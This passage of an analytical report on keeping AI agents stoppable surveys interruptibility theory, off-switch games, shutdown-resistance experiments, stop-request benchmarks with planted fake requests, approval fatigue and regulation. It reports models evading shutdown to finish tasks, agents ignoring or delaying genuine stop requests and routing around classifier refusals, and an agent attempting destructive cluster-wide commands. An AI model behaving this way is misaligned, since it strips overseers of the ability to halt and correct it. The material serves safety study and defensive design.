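where p(l) is the probability that the game lasts l moves. With two possible lengths, neutrality is highest, at 1, when each has a probability of one half. They also measure how many coins the agent collects compared with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible on both measures.

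Thorstad objects that this second measure leaves out how much the agent gives up. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two moves, or make the game last five moves and collect two. An ordinary agent takes the two coins. A POST agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5, yet gets a perfect score because it collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the POST agent would average 50.5, and the loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

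A partial reply is that the loss arises only when the agent can change how long it runs. A company that wants a longer run can order one. This reply works for a payment agent, which should not extend its own task. It works less well for an agent that must keep a service running for months, because an agent that is neutral about the length of its run might not try to avoid a crash.

### Learning from interruptions

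An agent can also learn from experience to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. If the robot learns that half its trips earn nothing, it will stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

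An agent is safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. In the long run, it acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. To make this possible, the interruption temporarily overrides the agent's action instead of appearing to the agent as an event in the world. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that anyone can make a policy interruptible this way, but that doing so may change what the agent learns.

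Whether it does depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Both keep an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation, and move it after every step towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

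γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each trip outside is a separate task. Going out earns nothing by itself, and carrying a box then earns 1. Q-learning values going out at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because carrying the box is still the best next action even when a person prevents it. Sorting is worth only 0.6, so the robot goes out. Sarsa counts the forced shutdowns, so its estimate averages 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by replacing the action the person imposed with one drawn from the robot's own policy when calculating its estimates.

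The proof assumes that the reward function is correct, that the agent can reach every situation from every other, and that it tries every action again and again. If people always interrupted the robot outside, it could never learn what carrying a box is worth. The button must therefore sometimes fail early in training and become fully reliable only in the limit. That may be tolerable in a simulator, but it would be unacceptable for a button that prevents injuries.

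The most serious objection for today's agents is that developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's behavior directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups these with Sarsa as methods that are not safely interruptible, but adds that a simple modification sometimes fixes them. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it always can. The problem is also limited because a deployed model usually does not learn from each task, so an aversion to stops would mostly have to come from training, where developers can choose how to score interrupted runs.

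Acting as if no interruption will come also has a disadvantage, because an agent that knows it will be switched off at two in the morning should leave its work in good order. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that preparing for a planned shutdown may require a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

All these proposals try to make the agent neutral about being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that an agent can instead have an incentive to let a human stop it. In the paper, a robot is uncertain whether the human will like the result of an action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Its goal is the outcome the human wants, so it benefits if the human vetoes a bad action.

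Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0. Then:

act at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

defer to a perfect judge = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The human blocks the action when it would do harm, and the chance to be stopped is worth 4 points to the robot. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad:

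defer = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring to the human is worth 5. At 40%, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the robot does better by ignoring the human.

The same calculation for any probability p that the action is good shows that deferring is better than acting as long as the human's error rate, e, is below 1 − p, the chance that the robot would be wrong to act. A robot that is 60% sure will tolerate an error rate of up to 40%, but one that is 99% sure will tolerate only 1%. More capable agents will often be more confident, so their incentive to defer may weaken as they become more powerful.

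People probably make fewer mistakes when the stakes are obvious. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out the threshold for a human whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it defers when

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β,

where a higher β means a more error-prone human. With σ and β both equal to 1, the robot defers if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Below that range it switches itself off, and above it the robot acts. Doubling its uncertainty makes the range four times as wide.

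Other work confirms that deference depends heavily on uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot that is certain about the action's value gains from asking the human only if the human is fully rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that deference to a human with limited rationality requires uncertainty, and warns against building agents on models that ignore uncertainty.

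But uncertainty does not help if it is about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error in how programmers set up the reward function can remove the incentive to obey. In an early example from Soares and colleagues, an agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would study people's reactions to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because no reaction could persuade it that drugging them was wrong. Designers can reduce this risk by having the agent consider a wider range of possible goals, but they cannot be sure that the right one is among them.

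### When the agent knows things the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant does not. The assistant writes code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations of system version and code are equally likely.

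| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it wrote. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so the person agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

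The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since this can lose only 1 point, and asks only about code for version 2.0. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so the average is (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares because not asking in some cases makes its questions more informative in others.

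The assistant could fix this by telling the person which code it wrote. The person could then approve only code that works, which would raise the average to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2, and the assistant could safely ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed. But they also found cases where giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or allowing only limited messages made the assistant defer less often. An approval request therefore needs to include everything the agent knows that could change the decision.

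### Several agents under one switch

An agent that defers when it works alone may not defer when it works with others. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a marketing manager who oversees two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48.

If the second agent has scrapped its campaign, the first expects 0.49 from waiting for the manager and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. But if the second agent launches without asking, the first expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching. Waiting is worse because the manager might then run only the second agent's campaign, which the first thinks is bad. The second agent reasons the same way, so both launch. The first then expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, although each would have expected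 about 0.4 if both had waited.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but even a small departure can bring it back. Their model covers only agents that decide simultaneously, cannot communicate, and never change their beliefs. Agents that could communicate might agree to wait. Still, a company that has tested each of its agents separately has not shown that they will all wait for approval when they share a budget.

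### Tests with an unfinished task

Language models do not follow any of these formal designs, so researchers have to observe what they do. The best-known test is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose results Thorstad reviews. They gave thirteen models a list of math problems and, partway through, told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

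The models resisted much less often when the researchers told them to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 resisted in none of the runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers explained that the shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, but it fell to 2% when they said the instruction took priority over all others.

Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance to shutdown can arise in leading models and be hard to remove. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found a simpler explanation. Their results suggest that the three leading models they tested were trying to follow conflicting instructions and had given the task priority. When the researchers also told the models how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable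 system would replace them, which should have increased resistance in a model that valued its own survival.

Thorstad adds that the experiment covered one harmless task, that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model, and that the other twelve results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. These are good reasons not to infer that AI will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, the claim Thorstad disputes, but they are less reassuring to someone trying to stop an agent today. A person who sees e-mails disappearing will probably type "stop" without explaining how or why, which is not enough for a model that needs a carefully worded request.

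### Stop requests in recorded work

Newer models have done much better. In *ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested seven models. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop and recorded the model's reply. They used 50 recordings from each of three sources: the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. With six versions of the request and ten cut-off points in each recording, there were 63,000 tests.

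In earlier experiments, the models had to guess whether a request to stop was genuine. In this one, a model could check the request's digital signature before deciding whether to stop, postpone or refuse. Postponing and carrying on with the task both counted as non-compliance.

With the signature check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without it, and planted 32 fake stop requests per model in files and query results that the agent read while working.

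| Model | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench, with check | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench, no check | Did not stop, SWE-chat, with check | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 |
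| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned stop requests on Terminal-Bench but none of those it could verify, and it obeyed only one fake. This looks more like caution about who sent the request than resistance to its operator. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request but obeyed most of the fakes, so anyone who could get text into its input could halt its work, and mistaken stops also do harm. A model that cannot tell who sent a request risks either ignoring genuine ones or obeying fakes.

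The improvement may not be due to the signature alone. The version with the check also identified the trusted operator and told the models exactly how to stop, and clear instructions were enough to end the resistance in DeepMind's experiment.

On SWE-chat, 61% of the responses that failed to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. A separate AI model sorted the agents' stated reasons for not complying. The most common on SWE-chat, at 26%, was that the task came first. In another 19%, the model agreed to stop without asking for a delay but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than defiance. On Terminal-Bench, the stated reason in 39% of cases was that the request was suspicious, though the model had checked whether it was genuine in few of those cases. These are only the models' stated reasons, and about half the cases on SWE-bench included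 none.

Some models responded to a stop request by trying to finish quickly. When a message told Kimi K3 that 95% of its token budget (the amount of text the agent may process) was gone and that it must stop immediately, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, models ignored this message more often than any other on both benchmarks, at 21% and 31%. They ignored a request in the name of a human overseer least often, at 1% and 3%. People who write stop messages should probably leave out deadlines and budgets, and say who is asking.

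The effect of timing varied. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, when more models said they had almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it became less suspicious. Companies also cannot rely on an agent to announce a refusal, because most non-compliant responses on the benchmarks issued the next command without refusing or postponing.

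Models may behave better when they recognize a test. Two other AI models rated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The benchmark tests averaged about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The SWE-chat tests averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore the best guide to ordinary work, although these ratings do not measure whether the tested models themselves suspected a test.

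Four of the seven models stopped every time on SWE-chat, in about 3,000 tests each. If those tests were independent, a true failure rate above 0.1% would be unlikely, but they came from only 50 sessions, so the uncertainty is larger. All the tasks involved software, and some of these models have successors that may behave differently.

The tests also begin only when the request to stop arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending that request would score as fully compliant. They suggest testing for this by giving agents some influence over whether anyone sends it. They also want to test models trained to have harmful goals of their own, since the agents they tested were only pursuing assigned tasks.

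## What revocability costs

Keeping an agent stoppable has drawbacks even if the agent obeys every genuine request to stop. People spend time watching it and answering its questions, which delays even correct work. Stopping it often discards useful work along with the mistake. Someone also has to build the controls and secure them, because anyone who gains access to them can halt the work too.

### Waiting and attention

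An agent can wait hours for an approval that takes a person seconds to give. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who regularly reviewed code that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, probably because the proposals spent longer in a queue.

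The longer wait did not lead reviewers to read more closely. They approved 30.1% of proposals in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The agents may have improved, which would make more approvals and fewer comments reasonable. However, the rise in approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against that explanation. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule it out.

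Anthropic avoided this problem in an experiment where the researchers knew which request was dangerous (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

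The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Part of the decline may also come from hasty testers, who would reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic was also making a case for its automatic replacement, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the control would be weak even if it caught twice as many dangerous commands as the one in seven measured.

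In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is not proof of carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they still exercise judgment when asked about the task as a whole.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, compares a system that asks its reviewer to approve five actions a day with one that asks for five hundred approvals. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and likely to approve a malicious one without reading it. Each request therefore takes time and also makes the reviewer's later answers worse. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that time pressure, fatigue and too much information had led them to give up reviewing.

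Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who leave a task to automation gradually lose the skills they would need to catch its errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Many people eventually turn off approval requests, so a company that requires approval for every action may end up with no human approval at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval had contributed to the damage in 80 of them. Users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

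### Discarded computation

Computers lose far less time to an interruption than people do. When someone changes an agent's instructions, the server running the model usually aborts the old request and starts a new one. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, a paper from NVIDIA, divide the resulting delay into two parts:

delay = time until the old work reaches a stopping point + time to process the whole new prompt.

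Before a model writes anything, it has to process all the text in its prompt and store intermediate results. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to change how a function works but not how other programs call it. Most of the prompt stays the same, but a server that starts from scratch has to process all of it again.

Across 18 aborted requests, 170 tokens (word fragments) of obsolete output still reached the recipient because they were already queued. When an interruption came while the model was processing a long prompt, the replacement request waited 3.21 seconds for the server to reach a stopping point. In a separate test, reprocessing about 4,000 tokens of shared text took almost four seconds, while reusing the stored results took 0.12 seconds.

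The researchers built a system called RETIRE that gives each attempt at a task a version number. When a new version replaces an old one, the server immediately refuses the old version's output and ends its remaining work at the next safe point. It then gives the new version the stored results for the text both versions share. This shortened the delay before the new version's first output by a median of 17.1%, from just over a second to just under. Faster stopping alone shortened the delay by 5.6%, and reuse alone by 10.3%.

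A fifth of a second hardly matters for one interruption, but interruptions can come in bursts. The researchers replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes from a month of recorded coding sessions, which included 24 interruptions across three tasks. With ordinary aborts, up to 22 abandoned attempts ran at the same time, and the server delivered 40,499 tokens of obsolete output. Over three replays, only three of the nine final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, all nine did, and no obsolete output got through.

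RETIRE slows text generation by about 1% when nobody interrupts. It provides no benefit if an ordinary cache still holds the shared text. Reuse also cannot help when a person cancels a task for good, because no new version will use the work. Even without RETIRE, a wait of a few seconds is trivial compared with waiting 13.5 hours for a reviewer.

### Mistaken and half-finished stops

An automatic check can greatly reduce the time agents spend waiting for people, but it will sometimes block harmless work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in which an AI model judges an agent's riskier actions before they run. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, a fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions and reduced that rate to 0.4%. But among 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions,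 the second stage raised the share wrongly allowed from 6.6% to 17%.

Even 0.4% adds up over a long task. If the errors were independent, a harmless task of 100 actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block:

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33.

A third of such tasks would fail if every block ended the session. Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way. It turns to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. This reduces the harm from mistaken refusals, but the agent may also get around a correct one. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

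A stop can also end the wrong task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else. In another, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips. An automatic check blocked the commands.

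Stopping the right agent can still leave a task half done. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system and someone halts it after 6,000. Neither system is complete, and staff may have to work with both until someone finishes or reverses the move. In a guide to AI kill switches, Stephen Bigelow of TechTarget recommends suspending only the faulty session where possible, so that it can resume later, and reserving a complete shutdown for faults serious enough to justify the disruption.

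Controls that can stop one session and spare the rest take more engineering than a single button that stops everything. Bigelow's guide calls for a control system separate from the agent, with logs, a way to roll back changes, and regular shutdown drills. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), coarse rules about what needs approval block safe actions, while very detailed ones become a burden to maintain. The technical overhead is small, since Khan's gate adds only milliseconds and renewing short leases puts little load on a network. Most of the expense is probably staff time, spent finding every way an agent can act and rehearsing for an emergency.

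### Knight Capital's failed rescue

Knight Capital, a large American broker, had no procedures to guide its staff when one of its trading systems malfunctioned on August 1, 2012. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

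Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that began that morning, but a technician had missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the eighth server now sent orders continuously.

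In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stock it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

Knight had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30, because an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. After the opening, senior employees saw an unusually large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router, and the monitoring screen did not show limits or raise an alarm. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, even though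 one of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The problem was that one server did not have the new code, but staff apparently blamed the code itself. In one attempt at a fix, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well, and the losses grew faster.

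Removing the new code did harm here because nobody had worked out what the servers would do without it, although removing recent changes is a normal and often good response to a failed update. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped Knight's positions from growing and required no diagnosis. It would also have interrupted legitimate orders, since the router normally handled around 1% of trading in US-listed shares, and Knight would still have had to close the positions it had already built up.

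The SEC found that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The broker settled the charges for $12 million, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. People should already understand the effects of an emergency stop, which is rarely possible with an improvised repair to a running system.

### A switch for whoever holds it

Attackers can use a company's own stop mechanism against it. On March 11, 2026, an attack disrupted the network of Stryker, an American medical technology company. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, the intruders probably got into the company's device management console. They reportedly used its built-in remote wipe command, which companies normally use for lost or stolen laptops, to reset connected devices.

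CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, responded by urging organizations to better secure such consoles. Requiring two people to confirm every mass command would make this kind of attack harder but would also slow a genuine emergency stop.

Customers may also distrust a supplier that could stop a system they depend on. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude from its supply chain after the company refused to relax contractual limits on the model's use. In a filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government warned that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" during military operations if it felt its red lines were being crossed. Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch and no technical ability to control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

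On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing military functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A federal judge in California had earlier ruled against the Pentagon in a separate case over a parallel measure.

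The majority was concerned with changes to the model's design, so the lack of an off switch did not resolve the case. A supplier can lose business because it has the power to interfere, even if it never uses that power. Operational ballistic missiles do not carry destruct receivers because of a similar fear that the wrong people could gain control of the switch. This is a good reason to give control of the stop to the person who delegated the task and, where possible, to withhold it from the supplier.

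### Pricing the ability to stop

A simple model can compare these costs with the benefit for a single task:

value = p × w × L − (R + M + A)

Here p is the chance that disqualifying news arrives in time, w is the chance that the stop works, and L is the loss that a successful stop avoids. R is the ongoing burden, including the demand on people's attention and the losses from waiting. M is the expected loss from mistaken stops, and A is the expected loss from abuse.

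Two examples with invented figures illustrate how much the cost of a mistake can vary. In the first, an agent tidies a shared folder in which every file has saved versions, so a mistake costs $40 of staff time to reverse. In the second, an agent makes an instant transfer of $500,000 that nobody can recover.

| | Folder, nobody watching | Folder, person watching | Transfer, no hold | Transfer, four-hour hold |
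|---|---|---|---|---|
| News arrives in time (p) | 1% | 5% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Stop works (w) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $40 | $40 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected benefit | $0.38 | $1.90 | $4.75 | $950 |
| Running cost (R) | $0.05 | $2.05 | $5 | $60 |
| Mistaken stops (M) | $0.10 | $0.10 | $2 | $20 |
| Abuse (A) | $0.01 | $0.01 | $1 | $1 |
| Value | $0.22 | −$0.26 | −$3.25 | $869 |

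For the folder, having a person watch makes it five times as likely that someone learns of the mistake in time, but this adds only $1.52 of benefit for $2 of attention, so watching isn't worth its running cost. A stop button with nobody watching is still worth having, but only just.

The value of being able to stop the transfer depends mainly on the chance that news arrives in time. Without a hold, the money leaves within seconds, so the ability to stop it is worth less than it costs, even with half a million dollars at stake. The hold makes timely news 200 times as likely. Making the stop itself more reliable matters much less. Raising its reliability from 95% to 99% would add $40 in value with the hold and 20 cents without it.

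The $1 estimate for abuse applies to a switch that affects only this transfer. Someone misusing a console that can halt every agent in a company could interrupt all their work at once, so abuse could become the largest cost.

The model also leaves out the harm a failed stop can cause, as happened at Knight. Suppose every failed attempt to stop the held transfer caused a second payment of the same size. At 95% reliability, the expected extra loss would be 0.002 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $50, which the company could tolerate. If the stop worked only half the time, the expected extra loss would cancel the benefit.

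### Competitive pressure

Competition may push companies to give up the ability to stop their agents. A company pays for its controls every day, while the loss they prevent may never happen and may fall partly on others. Knight's trades, for example, contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, and some other traders got worse prices as a result. A company that drops its controls can therefore be faster and cheaper than a careful rival until something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers judge agents largely by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as separate from quality.

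Militaries face the added risk that an enemy will attack the link they would use to order a stop. Jamming in Ukraine has encouraged the use of drones that complete an attack after losing contact. A force that waits for a person to decide may also lose to one that does not.

People may, however, delegate more when they can call a task back, which would make the ability to stop a selling point. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, whose company considered it too dangerous to let agents skip permission checks altogether. Kai now uses the automatic check for all coding work and runs three or four sessions in parallel, but still reviews actions that affect other teams. Anthropic also says that, at its business customers, users of the check submit about 25% more code changes. In its earlier study, experienced users more often let the agent run without approving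 individual actions, and also interrupted it more often.

This evidence comes from a company that sells the product, and the people who adopted the check may already have been more productive. The check also works before an action takes effect, so it is not a means of recall. Still, the evidence suggests that people delegate more when control takes less of their attention.

More delegation can also offset the gain in safety. If a control halves the expected harm per task but people then delegate three times as many tasks, total expected harm rises by half.

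Competition most threatens controls that take a lot of time, such as approval of every command, which many users have already abandoned. Companies have little competitive reason to remove a check that adds a few milliseconds. A control is also more likely to survive if it has other uses. For example, the Tomahawk's satellite link lets the US Navy divert a missile away from civilians or toward a more valuable target. There is less reason for optimism in war, because even if a commander prefers a weapon that can be recalled, the enemy may cut the link.

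Rules that bind every competitor can remove the advantage of dropping a control. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls before the rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded they were sufficient, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

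## How much revocability different tasks need

The SEC's rule requires brokers to control their trading systems, but few laws specify how easy an AI agent must be to stop. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other governance documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what it must preserve or when the system may restart.

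### Existing rules and guidance

The European Union's AI Act has a binding rule on stopping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge must be able to override or reverse a system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

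The article does not define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching one. Perez points out that it also does not specify who may order a stop or on what evidence. Another article of the Act requires companies that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk, but does not specify when they may restart it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission must issue guidelines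 on these requirements, which could fill some of the gaps. But an agent that pays a company's suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 would not cover it even once it applies.

Perez finds that no US law or order written for AI gives the government power to halt a running system. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

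Voluntary guidance goes further. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, universities and government institutes, published research priorities and ten principles for managing agents. One principle, interruptibility, covers reversing an agent's actions as well as halting it. Under this principle, developers should put the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with it, and should offer milder interventions such as slowing or pausing the agent. The companies using the agent decide when to intervene.

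Under the same principle, whoever controls the environment an agent runs in is responsible for reversing its effects where necessary. This may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both. This rule is a sensible default for files and databases, but it works less well for the 40 supplier payments. The company and its cloud provider control the computers the agents run on, but only the receiving banks can return money that has settled. The principles also leave the retirement of agents to future research, including how to revoke their credentials and end their sub-agents and background tasks.

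In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published voluntary standards for managing agents. They recommend automatic shutdown when an agent crosses set thresholds, with manual shutdown as a last resort, and human checkpoints after a certain time without supervision or a certain number of calls to outside software. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critique from March 2026, objects that an agent may have made its important decisions before it reaches a checkpoint. It adds that the standards treat shutdown as stopping a single agent, although "killing the parent does not recall the children" it has launched.

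The objection about sub-agents is right, since Deochake's five workers kept making calls after their orchestrator had died. The objection to checkpoints is only partly right. A checkpoint after every 50 calls cannot prevent a disastrous first call, but it limits a series of smaller mistakes to 50. The Berkeley standards also recommend flagging high-risk or unfamiliar behavior for human review, according to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026). Stanford Law School's critique promotes its author's own catalog of controls, which includes approval before sensitive actions and caps on spending, but the critique gives no time limit for a stop either.

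*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of sub-agents by proposing that large groups of agents trade and work together inside a controlled market. Stopping one agent would require reliable tracking of every process it had started or delegated elsewhere in the market. Such tracking is easier in a market whose operator sees every transaction than on the open internet. Zhu and Wang showed that a provider there can make it impossible to confirm that a task is over if it hides its pending jobs.

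Of these documents, only the AI Act will be legally binding. Article 14, the Singapore principles and *Distributional AGI Safety* do not specify how fast a stop must work or what evidence would show that it worked. The Berkeley standards contain measurable triggers, but these determine only when a stop begins. A company could therefore follow all this guidance and still have a stop button like the ones Khan tested, which showed a run as over while its tools were still acting.

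### Adapting the ICRC's order of preference

The AI guidance lists many controls but says little about which to choose when the best one is impossible. The ICRC does rank its demands for autonomous weapons, and the ranking carries over to agents fairly directly:

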